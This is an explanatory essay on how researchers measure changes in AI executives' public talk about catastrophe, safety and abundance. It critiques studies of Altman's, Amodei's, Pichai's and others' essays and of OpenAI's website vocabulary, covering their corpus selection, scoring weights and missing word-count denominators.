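# How AI Leaders' Language About Risk and Benefit Has Changed, and What That Shows About Their Beliefs

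## What does it mean to track AI leaders' language about risk and benefit?

AI leaders are the chief executives and founders of the companies that build the most capable AI models. The best known are Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started xAI. For more than a decade they have talked publicly about AI's possible harms and benefits, from human extinction to cures for every disease. A common impression is that they now talk less about extinction and more about cures. A small body of research, most of it from 2025 and 2026, uses counts of leaders' language to check impressions like this one. It is harder to determine whether those counts reflect what the leaders believe.

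A few famous quotations are not enough to establish how an AI leader's language has changed. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, a newsletter column from April 2026, compared remarks by Altman and his rivals from 2014 onwards and concluded that Altman had "spent a decade sounding the alarm". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), part of a safety nonprofit's ratings of AI companies, drew on one of the same sources, a 2015 blog post by Altman, and concluded that his communications had become "slightly more optimistic". Both may be right, since Altman could have kept warning about risk while becoming slightly more optimistic. But the writers chose which remarks to quote, and a small selection from a decade of speech cannot show how typical those remarks were.

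Content analysis is the usual remedy. A researcher first chooses a corpus, the set of texts to study, and divides it into passages, which may be sentences, answers or paragraphs. A codebook sets out the rules for assigning passages to categories. Coders, who may be people or language models, apply those rules to every passage, including those unlikely to be quoted in the press. The researcher counts the passages in each category only after this coding is done.

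Most of the relevant language from AI leaders falls into three categories. Catastrophe language is talk of extinction, loss of control or mass harm. Safety language is talk of preventing or managing harm, from testing products to controlling superhuman systems. Abundance language is talk of large benefits such as cures, wealth and shared prosperity.

Altman's 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* calls superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Anyone coding the text would classify that phrase as catastrophe language. Ten years later, in the essay "The Gentle Singularity", Altman (2025) predicted that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, which is abundance language almost by definition. Together, the two phrases make it look as if Altman changed his mind.

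Someone could also use the same two texts to argue that Altman had grown more worried. In the second part of the 2015 post, reproduced in full in the forum post *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, he grants an "obvious upside case" in which machine intelligence solves many of humanity's serious problems. In the 2025 essay, he warns that a small misalignment, multiplied across hundreds of millions of users, can do a great deal of damage. The path forward he proposes there begins with solving the alignment problem, which means finding a reliable way to make AI systems act on what people want over the long term.

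The "upside" passage is also hard to code, because Altman went on to say that he did not consider the upside the default case. A codebook that records mentions would count a benefit that the writer thinks probably won't happen, but one that records expectations would leave it out or classify it as pessimism.

Some sentences combine safety, abundance and catastrophe language. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay from October 2024, Amodei explained that he focuses on risks because they are all that stands between humanity and a "fundamentally positive future". The focus on risks is safety language, and the positive future is abundance language. The risks count as catastrophe language on a fairly generous reading, since the word alone could cover anything from extinction to a failed product launch. If the codebook allows only one code per passage, the coder has to discard two of the three,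 but if it allows several, the sentence counts toward all three totals.

How a passage is coded also depends on where it begins and ends. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reports Altman's remark at an Airbnb conference that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", but that in the meantime "there'll be great companies". The Future of Life Institute's ratings quote what appears to be the same remark but stop at "world". The shorter version mentions only catastrophe, while the longer one is half a joke and includes a commercial benefit that may or may not meet the definition of abundance. A coder who treated the whole interview as one passage would also have to record safety language, because Altman said that in President Obama's place he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research.

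After coding the text, researchers divide each count by the amount of text to get a rate. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of company annual reports, shows why this is necessary. The number of reports that mentioned AI risk rose about 23-fold, from 28 in 2020 to 643 in 2025, but the share rose only about 15-fold, from 2.8% to 41.2%, because the corpus also grew. For essays and speeches, which vary widely in length, mentions per 1,000 words is a more natural measure. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) compares Altman's "The Intelligence Age," which is about 1,000 words long, with an essay by Amodei of about 10,000 words. If each essay contained five promises of cures, the rate would be 5 for Altman and 0.5 for Amodei.

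### Five statements and their dates

Accounts of the decade repeatedly cite a few texts, including the 2015 post, the 2025 essay and the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the statement, joining a call for governments and the public to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It is 22 words long, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023). "The Intelligence Age" followed sixteen months later. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says superintelligence is on the way* (2024) highlighted its promise of "massive prosperity", while Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, led with its timetable for superintelligence.

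| Date | Statement | Who and where | Main language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | "Machine intelligence", parts 1 and 2 | Altman, personal blog | Catastrophe in part 1, safety in part 2 |
| 30 May 2023 | Extinction statement | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and many others, on a nonprofit's website | Catastrophe and safety in one sentence |
| 23 September 2024 | "The Intelligence Age" | Altman, personal website | Abundance |
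| October 2024 | "Machines of Loving Grace" | Amodei, personal website | Abundance, after a preface on risk |
| 10 June 2025 | "The Gentle Singularity" | Altman, personal blog | Abundance, with alignment as the first step |

The table is poor evidence of a shift from fear to hope after 2023. Altman wrote the 2015 post before OpenAI existed. The 2023 statement is a single sentence about extinction, so it left out benefits such as cures. Amodei's essay is optimistic because he set out to describe what happens "if everything goes right". He had read drafts of Altman's 2015 post, so he was close to this conversation from the start, yet the table contains nothing by him alone before that essay.

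### Thirty years of one newspaper

The best full-scale model of the method is a study of journalists, *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017). Fast and Horvitz started with every New York Times article from January 1986 to the middle of 2016, more than 3 million. They used paragraphs as passages because a single sentence may refer to AI only as "it", and people labeling a whole article tend to miss the relevant part. They kept the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", a little over 8,000, and paid three online workers to read each one. The workers rated how pessimistic or optimistic the paragraph was about AI's future on a five-point scale and ticked any specific hopes or concerns they found, such as better healthcare or loss of control.

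The three workers did not always tick the same boxes, so Fast and Horvitz had to decide how many ticks were enough to code a paragraph for a concern. They tested the options on one concern, military uses of AI, by checking the paragraphs themselves. Accepting a single tick caught every true case they knew of, but about one in five of the hits was false. Requiring two ticks removed the false hits but lost 41% of the true ones, and requiring all three lost 82%. They settled on one tick for every category because many of the concerns were rare. Requiring two would have cut the number of paragraphs coded as military by about half, even though the newspaper's text was the same.

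They then computed, for each year, the share of AI articles with at least one paragraph that voiced a given hope or concern. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the period. The share voicing fear of losing control of AI more than tripled compared with the 1980s, though this figure rests on only 231 mentions in thirty years. The share voicing hope for AI in healthcare also rose. Language about catastrophe and language about abundance can therefore rise together, so a rise in one is not evidence of a fall in the other.

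Fast and Horvitz wrote that analyses of this kind "can reveal trends in beliefs, interest, and sentiment", and they treated the newspaper as a proxy for public opinion. To test the proxy, they trained a classifier on the workers' labels, ran it over five years of Reddit posts, and found a similar rise in talk of losing control. A similar shift in two quite different groups of writers is decent evidence that some public attitudes had changed too.

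That inference does not carry over to one person. A newspaper's average reflects hundreds of reporters quoting thousands of people, so no one person can change it much, whereas Altman can change his own average in an afternoon. He also has reasons to, since investors, regulators and prospective employees all read what he writes. The check on Reddit has no counterpart either, because a leader chooses what to say in every public statement. Comparing his essays with his interviews therefore doesn't provide an independent check, but private records might.

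The leaders' own statements also affect the newspaper series. One of the 2015 articles that Fast and Horvitz quote as an example of growing concern is about what worries Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. When reporters cover an alarming interview with Musk, the rate of alarm in the newspaper rises, even if the public is no more worried than before.

### Four ways to get a trend

Suppose a careful study found that Altman used catastrophe language half as often in 2025 as in 2015. The drop could have at least four causes, alone or in combination: a change in his beliefs, his message, his audience or the way his language was measured.

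He may simply have changed his mind, and he had reason to. In 2015 he thought superhuman machine intelligence was probably decades away and could only speculate about how it would behave. By September 2024 he thought it might arrive in "a few thousand days", and he had years of experience with working systems. Those changes would probably have shifted his estimate of the danger, up or down.

A leader can also change what he says without changing his beliefs. In October 2024, Amodei published an essay of some 10,000 words about AI's benefits, in which he explained why he had previously said little about them. He thought market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas action could change the risks. He also didn't want to sound like a propagandist for his own product, disliked the prophetic tone of some other AI company leaders, and thought a science-fiction flavour made people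 take the subject less seriously. By his own account, he had thought all along that most people underestimate both the upside and the risks, so the essay's emphasis on benefits was a change of message.

Commercial timing suggests the same reading. Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026) reported in June that AI chief executives had softened their warnings about job losses, just as rumours spread that OpenAI and Anthropic would soon sell shares to the public. The timing is weak evidence on its own, because an executive who had honestly come to doubt his forecast of mass unemployment would also soften it.

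A leader's language can change because the audience has changed. In 2015, Altman ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, and wrote on his own blog. By 2024 he ran one of the most closely watched companies in the world and addressed the general public. If a leader always gave senators one kind of answer and business podcasters another, accepting more podcast invitations would create a trend in the leader's statements, even though the answers to each audience had stayed the same.

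Finally, the trend may come from how the language is measured. In a 2015 post, Altman explained that he preferred "machine intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because "artificial" suggested something not real or not very good. When applied to the first part of that post, the word filter from the New York Times study keeps three paragraphs: one that mentions the Stanford AI lab, one that mentions killer robots, and the footnote about terminology. It discards the paragraph about the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity. "The Gentle Singularity" uses "AI" freely, so the filter would keep far more of it. A study that used this filter would miss much of the catastrophe language at the start of the decade and could hide a real decline in it.

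### How much evidence there is

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, describes the body of large-scale research on AI discourse as "relatively small". There is even less research on AI leaders, and as of December 2026, no published study appears to have coded the same leaders' interviews, essays and testimony across the whole decade.

The evidence comes from studies that each cover only part of the subject. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) covers the full period from 2015 to 2025, but it examines OpenAI's company publications, not its leaders' speech. *The Compulsory Imaginary* examines two essays published within weeks of each other, too close together to show a trend. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) includes 14 texts by executives and investors, but none by Musk or Hassabis, because neither had written anything that met its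 criteria. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, 2025) analyses arguments about AI risk on one podcast. The Future of Life Institute bases its verdicts on selected quotations.

Some existing collections could eventually become part of a proper corpus. Lovely's *A Compilation of Tech Executives' Statements on AI Existential Risk* gathers what the heads of the large technology companies have said on the subject, and the website Frontier Voices lets visitors sort leaders' statements by person, source type, topic and year. Somebody would still have to write the codebook and find the missing material, much of which is in recorded interviews without transcripts. Until then, anyone who describes a ten-year trend is combining studies that differ in speaker, venue and coding rules, and an apparent shift from one study to the next may come from any of those differences.

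## What do the leaders' own essays show?

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, by Héctor Pérez-Urbina of the University of Cambridge, is the closest thing to a scored series of leaders' own writing. He scored two texts each by seven technology executives and investors, published between 2017 and 2025, for their faith in technology. For five of the seven, the later text scored higher. His abstract describes a general increase in such language after the launch of ChatGPT, which resembles the shift from fear to hope that casual readers think they have noticed. The pairs of texts support this only weakly, mostly because of how he picked them.

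The "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine" is Pérez-Urbina's own term for an excessive and often uncritical trust in technology as the best way to solve social problems. It is narrower than optimism about AI, since someone can expect AI to cure most cancers and still think that laws and institutions will determine whether the cures reach anyone. He wanted a measure that would distinguish that person from someone who holds the doctrine.

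### From 19 people to 14 texts

In March 2025 he began by listing the chief executives and chief technology officers of the five companies with the largest shares of the generative AI market: Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. He then added the managing partners of four very large venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic, and the two top executives of the chipmaker Nvidia. He included Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk because of their public influence. This "AI executive elite" had 19 members, of whom eleven were chief executives, three were technology chiefs and five were investors.

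Next he searched for book chapters, op-eds and blog posts these people had written about the effects of AI or technology on society. Each text had to be at least 750 words long and date from 2017 or later. He chose 2017 because Google researchers published the design behind today's language models that year. He found 32 texts, too many for the close reading he planned, so he ranked the authors by engagement. Each author's engagement score was the average of the total number of words written (on a logarithmic scale) and the number of separate publication dates, both rescaled from 0 to 1. Seven authors scored above 0.5, and he kept two texts from each.

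Four of the seven run AI companies or divisions: Altman, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. The other three, Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja, are investors who finance AI but do not build it. They account for six of the 14 texts.

Pérez-Urbina left out short posts because they contain too little for a close reading. He left out most speech because it is longer and vaguer than writing, and because tone and gesture complicate the analysis. Those reasons are fair, but following them meant leaving out Musk and Hassabis. His rules also excluded three of the five statements that come up repeatedly in accounts of the decade. Altman's 2015 post was too early, the 2023 extinction statement was 728 words too short, and "The Gentle Singularity" appeared three months after he finished collecting.

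A speech was still eligible if it had been posted as a blog entry, and two were included on that basis: Amodei's prepared remarks for the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023 and Pichai's address to the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025.

### How the scores work

Pérez-Urbina used two sets of codes. The first has twelve codes for faith in technology. Some cover ways of framing a problem, such as treating a social question as a technical one or overrating efficiency. Others cover beliefs about technology itself, such as the conviction that it is always the answer. The two that mattered most are the promise of a utopian future and the claim that technology is the essential or inevitable engine of progress. The second set has an opposite for each of the twelve, used for passages that explicitly contradict it.

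Ten further codes record how an author responds to concerns about AI. An author can acknowledge a risk or mention that other people worry about it. He can address it with a technical solution, a non-technical solution, a justification or a refutation. He can also deflect it by dismissing it, minimising it, changing the subject or presenting it as a good thing.

Every code counts for or against the doctrine with a weight of 1 or 2. The "pro" total contains the twelve faith codes, along with technical solutions, dismissals and the other reassuring responses. The "anti" total contains explicit contradictions of the doctrine, non-technical solutions (weight 2) and acknowledgements of risk (weight 1). All counts are per 1,000 words. Two formulas turn the totals into scores:

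adherence = pro − anti

balance = the smaller of pro and anti ÷ (pro + anti)

Adherence is positive when a text leans towards the doctrine and negative when it leans away. Balance runs from 0, when a text is completely one-sided, to 0.5, when the two totals are equal.

Suppose an essay of 2,000 words contains ten promises of utopia, two technical solutions, one non-technical solution and four acknowledgements of risk. The rates per 1,000 words are 5, 1, 0.5 and 2. The pro total is 2 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 12, and the anti total is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 2 = 3. Adherence is 12 − 3 = 9, and balance is 3 ÷ (12 + 3) = 0.2. If every category had a weight of 1, the same essay would have an adherence of 3.5 and a balance of about 0.29.

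So the weights can more than double a score. Pérez-Urbina says they are subjective. He gave more weight to core beliefs and forceful moves, and he argues that equal weights would be just as subjective, since they assume that every move matters equally. That is true, but it is a reason to calculate the scores with both sets of weights and see whether the rankings change, which he does not report doing.

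The scores also don't measure fear of AI. If a leader warns that people could lose control of AI and then proposes technical research to prevent it, the warning adds 1 to the anti total and the proposal adds 2 to the pro total, so he scores as more devoted to the doctrine than if he had said nothing. Much safety language therefore raises adherence. Acknowledging a risk adds the same single point whether the risk is human extinction or a fake video. A rise in adherence therefore doesn't show that leaders are talking less about catastrophe, although a reader who sees only the chart could easily think it does.

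### Promises, and warnings that come before them

The average text had an adherence score of 13.37, a moderate lean towards the doctrine. Scores ran from about −23 to 55, with a standard deviation of 22.49, so the average describes few of the leaders well. Pérez-Urbina concludes that the elite has no single view, and the scores support that conclusion.

Promises of utopia and claims of inevitability were the two most common marks of faith, and they appeared together in 10 of the 14 texts. In "The Intelligence Age", Altman promises prosperity for everyone, then describes how thousands of years of discovery taught humanity to "melt sand" and turn it into thinking machines. The promise gives readers a reason to want AI, and the long history makes its arrival look like something nobody in particular decided. Emilio Barkett makes the same point about this passage in *The Compulsory Imaginary*,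 noting that the "we" who melt the sand are all of humanity and that Altman mentions no company or investor there.

Acknowledgement of risk was by far the most common critical element, and explicit contradictions of the doctrine were extremely rare. But in 13 of the 14 texts, the author acknowledged a risk and then offered reassurance, usually a technical solution or a reason not to worry. Pérez-Urbina regards this as the most insidious pattern in the corpus because readers see that the author shares their concern, relax, and accept the idea that the remedy for technology's harms is more technology.

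*The AI Action Summit* (Pichai, 2025), a speech given in Paris, discusses risks only after long passages on protein research, flood forecasts and driverless cars. Pichai mentions factual errors, deepfakes, effects on work, energy demand and the digital divide. A few lines later he says, "The biggest risk could be missing out", and then that every generation worries about new technology and is nearly always wrong. He says he had been uncomfortable watching his children learn mathematics with smartphones, but they turned out fine.

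Barkett found the pattern independently and calls it "qualified acknowledgment". Altman concedes in "The Intelligence Age" that the story will not be entirely positive, and says in the same sentence that the upside is too large to pass up. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) noted one specific downside in the essay, disruption to the labour market. Altman responds to it with the example of lamplighters. He says nobody today wishes they were one, and a lamplighter who saw the modern world would find its prosperity unimaginable.

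I think most readers would find the figure of 13 out of 14 less damning after trying the rule on other kinds of writing. A doctor who names a side effect and then explains how to treat it has also acknowledged a risk and followed it with a technical solution, as has an engineer who describes how a bridge might fail and then specifies thicker cables. Pérez-Urbina scored no texts by critics of AI or by authors in other industries, so we can't tell whether AI executives reassure more than anyone else does.

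He knows that the order of the sentences isn't conclusive, and says that a sincere acknowledgement would lead to a range of solutions, including non-technical ones. Under Barkett's sharper test, a warning must narrow the claims that follow it or open up a real alternative. Altman's sentence fails that test because the essay's promises would be the same without it. A warning that led an author to withdraw a forecast or accept a limit on his own company would pass, even if he then recommended a technical fix.

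The pattern also doesn't help identify a trend, because executives and investors were already following their warnings with reassurance well before the boom. Four of the 14 texts appeared before ChatGPT, and at least three of those have the pattern, since only one of the 14 lacks it.

### Seven pairs

The evidence for change comes from comparing each author's earlier text with his later one.

| Author | Earlier text | Later text | Gap | Adherence |
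|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Newspaper op-ed, July 2024 | Essay on personal website, September 2024 | 2 months | 9.51 to 55.15 |
| Andreessen | Blog essay, June 2023 | Blog manifesto, October 2023 | 4 months | Rose |
| Suleyman | Book, September 2023 | Policy journal article, January 2024 | 4 months | Fell |
| Amodei | Summit remarks, November 2023 | Essay on personal website, October 2024 | 11 months | Rose from about −23 |
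| Taneja | Book, March 2018 | Book, January 2022 | Nearly 4 years | Did not rise |
| Pichai | Newspaper op-ed, January 2020 | Summit speech, February 2025 | 5 years | −6.35 to 28.83 |
| Khosla | Web essay, September 2017 | Web essay, September 2024 | 7 years | −0.94 to 32.38 |

Five rises out of seven would be weak evidence even if the texts were perfectly matched. If each author were equally likely to go up or down, at least five of the seven would go up about 23% of the time (29 of the 128 possible patterns). Three of the four who run AI companies or divisions went up, and at least three of four would do so by chance 31% of the time.

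The texts are not matched, and Pérez-Urbina's selection rule made the mismatch worse. When an author had more than two eligible texts, Pérez-Urbina preferred a pair of different types, such as a book chapter and an op-ed. This helps show the range of an author's language, but it is a very poor way to measure change because the earlier and later texts then differ in genre as well as date. Barkett compared two essays of the same genre to avoid differences like those between a shareholder letter and testimony to Congress, but left the study of change over time to future work.

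The mismatch between texts is worst for the people who run AI companies. Altman, Amodei, Pichai and Suleyman all changed format, occasion or both, while each of the three investors has two texts of roughly the same kind.

**Altman.** His pair of texts is the most useful of the seven for judging the method, because they were published only two months apart. The first, a July 2024 op-ed in the Washington Post, was a policy argument. Ma (2024) reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat* that Altman warned that authoritarian governments could use AI to entrench themselves and build cyberweapons, and called for tighter security, more data centres and power plants, export rules and international norms. The second, "The Intelligence Age", was about where civilisation is going. Adherence rose by almost 46 points between the two.

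Altman's 46-point rise is bigger than Pichai's over five years (35 points) or Khosla's over seven (33). Altman's views may have changed sharply that summer, but a new subject and a new outlet are a much more likely explanation. If a change of subject and outlet can raise the score by 46 points, it can also produce a rise as large as Pichai's.

Adherence and balance are both calculated from the same two totals, pro and anti, so we can work out those totals from the published scores. The op-ed has a pro total of about 17 and an anti total of about 7, while the essay has about 61 and 6. Altman's critical language hardly changed, but he made far more promises per 1,000 words. Because the essay is so short, each extra promise of utopia raised the score by about two points. In Amodei's much longer essay, the same promise would add 0.2.

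**Pichai's** critical language did shrink. His scores imply that his anti total fell by roughly two-thirds, from about 26 to 8, while his pro total rose from about 20 to 37.

But the 2020 op-ed, in the Financial Times, was about why governments should regulate AI. The scoring treats regulation as a non-technical solution and gives it double weight on the anti side, so a piece devoted to it was bound to score low. The Next Web's *Sundar Pichai says AI should be regulated, asks governments to step up* (2020) quotes his concern about deepfakes and repressive uses of facial recognition, and his view that companies should not let market forces decide how people use the technology. In Paris he was speaking to heads of government at a summit about action and investment. He still wanted policy to address risks, but without holding back innovation, and preferably by filling gaps in existing law.

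His position may have changed less than his score. On the day the op-ed came out, The Next Web's *Sundar Pichai offers a cryptic warning against over-regulating AI* (2020) read it as an attempt to head off stricter rules by welcoming mild ones. On that reading, Pichai wanted light regulation in both years and felt free to say so more bluntly in 2025. As far as the quotations and the transcript show, neither text contains catastrophe language, so he didn't drop any between the two.

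**Khosla**, an investor, shows the clearest change. Both of his texts are web essays on the prospects for AI, and between 2017 and 2024 he went from near-perfect balance (0.49) to a clear lean towards the doctrine (0.26). In his 2017 title he called AI scary "for the right reasons", and in his 2024 title he asked whether it would bring dystopia or utopia. He still discussed the problems at some length in the later essay, which has an anti total of about 18, roughly three times that of "The Intelligence Age", but he added a great deal about AI's promise. If any pair in the study records a change of outlook, it is probably this one, though Khosla doesn't run an AI company.

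Suleyman is the only author whose adherence fell after the launch of ChatGPT, and his later text was also more balanced. Pérez-Urbina cites that text as an example of "benign techno-optimism", his term for enthusiasm that the author seriously qualifies with non-technical remedies and with doubts about inevitable progress. The fall may not show that Suleyman became more cautious, because any change of mind would have had to happen within four months, and the later text is an article about how to contain AI in Foreign Affairs, a journal for policymakers. His fall is therefore open to the same objection as Altman's rise.

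The most critical text in the corpus is Amodei's speech at a safety summit. Its set topic was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for tying stronger safeguards to more capable models, so it naturally focused on risks rather than benefits such as cures for disease. Eleven months later he published "Machines of Loving Grace", which was deliberately about benefits. The essay's more positive tone follows from this difference in topic.

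### Before and after ChatGPT

Pérez-Urbina also claims that the elite polarised over time. The four most devoted texts and the two most critical ones all date from late 2023 or after. He links the surge in enthusiasm to technical breakthroughs, heavy investment, rivalry with China and a new American administration that preferred speed to caution.

All of those things happened, but ten of the 14 texts appeared after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, so the highest and lowest scores had a good chance of falling in that period anyway. If scores were unrelated to dates, both would fall among the later ten texts about half the time. All six of the texts he names would do so only about 7% of the time, which is stronger evidence of a link. But he named those six after seeing the scores, and two texts by the same author are not independent.

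Some of his supporting counts are even weaker. He points out that four of the five texts that did most to push concerns aside came after ChatGPT. If the five were spread at random, an average of 3.6 would fall after ChatGPT, and four or more would fall after it 55% of the time.

A change in who is writing could also explain the wider spread. Altman, Amodei and Andreessen wrote most of the texts at the extremes, but the corpus contains nothing by them from before 2023, so they may have been just as far apart in 2019. Khosla, Pichai and Taneja wrote the four early texts, and only Khosla and Pichai have texts from both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The claim that individuals changed after the launch is therefore based on only two people.

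Pérez-Urbina also notes that 18 of the 19 did not sign the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for an immediate pause in training the most powerful systems, and takes this as a sign of divergence from the safety debate. That is a stretch, because three of the 18, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, publicly acknowledged the danger two months later by signing the statement on extinction.

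### One reader

Pérez-Urbina did the coding himself. His paper mentions no second coder or test of intercoder reliability, so nobody knows how closely another reader's scores would match his. He published his codes, weights and selection rules, so another reader could repeat the coding to check.

His own opposition to the doctrine makes a second reader more desirable. He compares the doctrine to a contagion and his method to a diagnostic kit and, to his credit, openly describes the paper as "a piece of anti-TSD discourse from a concerned techno-optimist" (TSD is the doctrine). But many of the codes require a judgement about motive or tone, such as whether a writer is minimising a concern or putting it in proportion, and a reader who opposes the doctrine will probably resolve more of the doubtful cases against the writer.

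Pérez-Urbina counts "Machines of Loving Grace" as benign techno-optimism because its enthusiasm comes with real counterarguments and non-technical remedies. Barkett concluded that the essay's concessions have no effect on its argument, and that Amodei's criticism of prophetic talk mainly makes his own prophecy more credible. Both are critics of the industry and quote the essay at length, but they disagree about the distinction that Pérez-Urbina's scores are supposed to capture.

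In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina does not treat the five rises as proof that leaders changed their minds. He warns that differences between two texts by one author, particularly if published close together, need not indicate a trend or a change in convictions. They may reflect the purpose, the audience, the outlet or the week's news. He adds that he studied public positions, which are often strategic, rather than private beliefs. His abstract and his account of the "discursive shift" are bolder than this warning, but the data support only the warning.

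Pichai's summit speeches from 2025 and 2026 are a better pair to compare. A year after speaking in Paris, he addressed world leaders at the next summit in the series, in New Delhi, and Google published the transcript as *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI* (Pichai, 2026). The speaker, type of event and format are the same, so genre would be a much less likely explanation for any difference between the speeches, though the comparison would cover only twelve months.

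## What do word counts in company publications show?

AI leaders have written too few comparable essays for anyone to measure a trend in them. Company websites offer far more text, and most of it has a date. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, by Melissa Wilfley, Mengting Ai and Madelyn Rose Sanfilippo of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, covers what OpenAI published between December 2015 and July 2025. By their count, "safe" and its variants appeared 30 times on the company's website in 2018 and 687 times in 2024. This increase alone doesn't show that OpenAI had become far more worried about safety, or keener to seem so, because the counts aren't adjusted for how much text it published each year and some of the words changed meaning over the period.

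### 424 articles, and either 30 or 180 publications

The three researchers collected 424 articles from the News and Research sections of OpenAI's website. They also found 180 research publications by OpenAI staff, alone or with outside co-authors. Of these, 137 were on the preprint server arXiv and 43 on OpenAI's own site.

The paper also gives the number of publications as 30, because the researchers used a smaller set for close reading. Of the 180 publications, 31 contained "ethics", "ethical" or a related word, and one of those was not accessible through OpenAI's website. The other 30 and the 424 web articles make up the stated corpus of 454 documents. The researchers used all 180 publications for the keyword counts and topic maps. Any share has to be calculated from the 180, because the 30 were selected for containing an ethics word.

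The researchers listed 75 concepts and grouped the variants of each, so that "safe", "safety" and "safely" counted as one. Software then reduced words to their base forms and counted each concept by year. The researchers also audited part of the corpus by hand, reading the web articles that used an ethics word or had a safety tag and recording where the word appeared and how it was used.

To find topics they had not listed in advance, Wilfley and colleagues extracted common two- and three-word phrases, used a language model to represent each phrase as a list of numbers, and grouped phrases with similar numbers. Topics such as engineering, governance, security and public engagement overlapped on the website, while law and governance were separate from the other topics in the publications. They conclude that OpenAI combines many different concerns into a single idea of "AI safety" when it addresses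 the public. That is plausible, but the published map combines all the years, so it can't show when this happened.

### Counts without a denominator

These are the annual counts for five of the nine words in the paper's main table, all from web articles.

| Year | safe | risk | alignment | policy | ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 (December only) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2016 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
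| 2017 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 143 | 0 |
| 2018 | 30 | 11 | 2 | 83 | 0 |
| 2019 | 121 | 19 | 5 | 27 | 2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 9 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| 2021 | 24 | 12 | 4 | 11 | 2 |
| 2022 | 64 | 45 | 57 | 20 | 0 |
| 2023 | 384 | 203 | 37 | 92 | 1 |
| 2024 | 687 | 386 | 40 | 122 | 7 |
| 2025 (to July) | 322 | 199 | 18 | 57 | 3 |

OpenAI was a research laboratory in 2018 and a large consumer business by 2024, with many more products and policies to write about. The paper gives no yearly totals of words or articles, so readers cannot convert its counts into rates. Uses of "safe" rose 23-fold between 2018 and 2024, but if the amount of text also rose 23-fold, the rate did not change.

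Growth in the number of articles probably can't explain the whole rise, because the corpus has only 424 articles. If 17 of them were from 2018, a 23-fold increase would put about 389 in 2024 and leave 18 for the other nine years. If more than 17 were from 2018, the total would exceed 424. So mentions per article almost certainly went up. But articles may also have become longer, in which case mentions per 1,000 words rose by less.

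Mentions of "safe" appear to fall by about half in 2025, mostly because the count covers only seven months of that year. There were 322 mentions in those months, a pace that would give about 550 over a full year, or a fifth fewer than in 2024.

Although the total word counts are missing, two words can be compared within the same year because both counts come from the same text. In 2022, "safe" appeared 64 times and "alignment" 57 times. By 2024, "safe" was 17 times as common as "alignment", a change that growth in output can't explain. The website's vocabulary shifted towards the broader word, since "safe" also covers topics such as child protection and product testing. It is less clear how much this shift matters, because a few long posts could account for most of the 57 uses of "alignment" in 2022.

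The same comparison provides no evidence of a shift from talk of safety to talk of abundance, or the reverse. The closest phrase to abundance language in the table is "benefit humanity", which appeared 4 times in 2019 and 18 times in both 2023 and 2024. The ratio of "safe" to "benefit humanity" was about 30 to 1 in 2019, 21 to 1 in 2023 and 38 to 1 in 2024. None of the nine words, including "risk", refers specifically to catastrophe.

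Wilfley and colleagues focused mainly on "ethics", and they conclude that OpenAI "increasingly omits an ethics vocabulary". Their table doesn't show a decline. The word was absent until 2019 and peaked at seven in 2024, so OpenAI rarely used it but didn't give it up. The peak is partly due to a job title, since the article with the most ethics words announces a new compliance officer who used to be Chief Ethics and Compliance Officer at Uber.

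The ethics row's total of 16 is also puzzling. It matches the number of web articles that contain an ethics word, but the audit found that 11 of those articles use such a word once and the other five do so two or three times each, so there are at least 21 mentions. The row may therefore count articles instead of mentions, or leave out forms such as "ethical". The researchers report that "safe" appears more than a hundred times as often as "ethics", but that comparison is unsound if the two rows count different things.

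### When a word changes its meaning

The word "policy" appeared 143 times on OpenAI's website in 2017, more than in any other year. It mostly referred to a concept in reinforcement learning rather than to government policy. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, and a policy is the rule by which the system chooses its next action. That July, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) introduced a way of improving such rules in small, stable steps. OpenAI's post announcing the method uses "policy" or "policies" about ten times, always in the technical sense.

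By 2023 the typical phrases were "usage policy" and "policy proposals". This is semantic drift, a change in a word's meaning over time. OpenAI's writing about rules and governance had probably grown a great deal, even though the total count for "policy" fell from 143 in 2017 to 122 in 2024. Wilfley and colleagues identified the drift by looking at the neighbouring words. They did not publish separate counts for the two senses, so the size of the growth is unknown.

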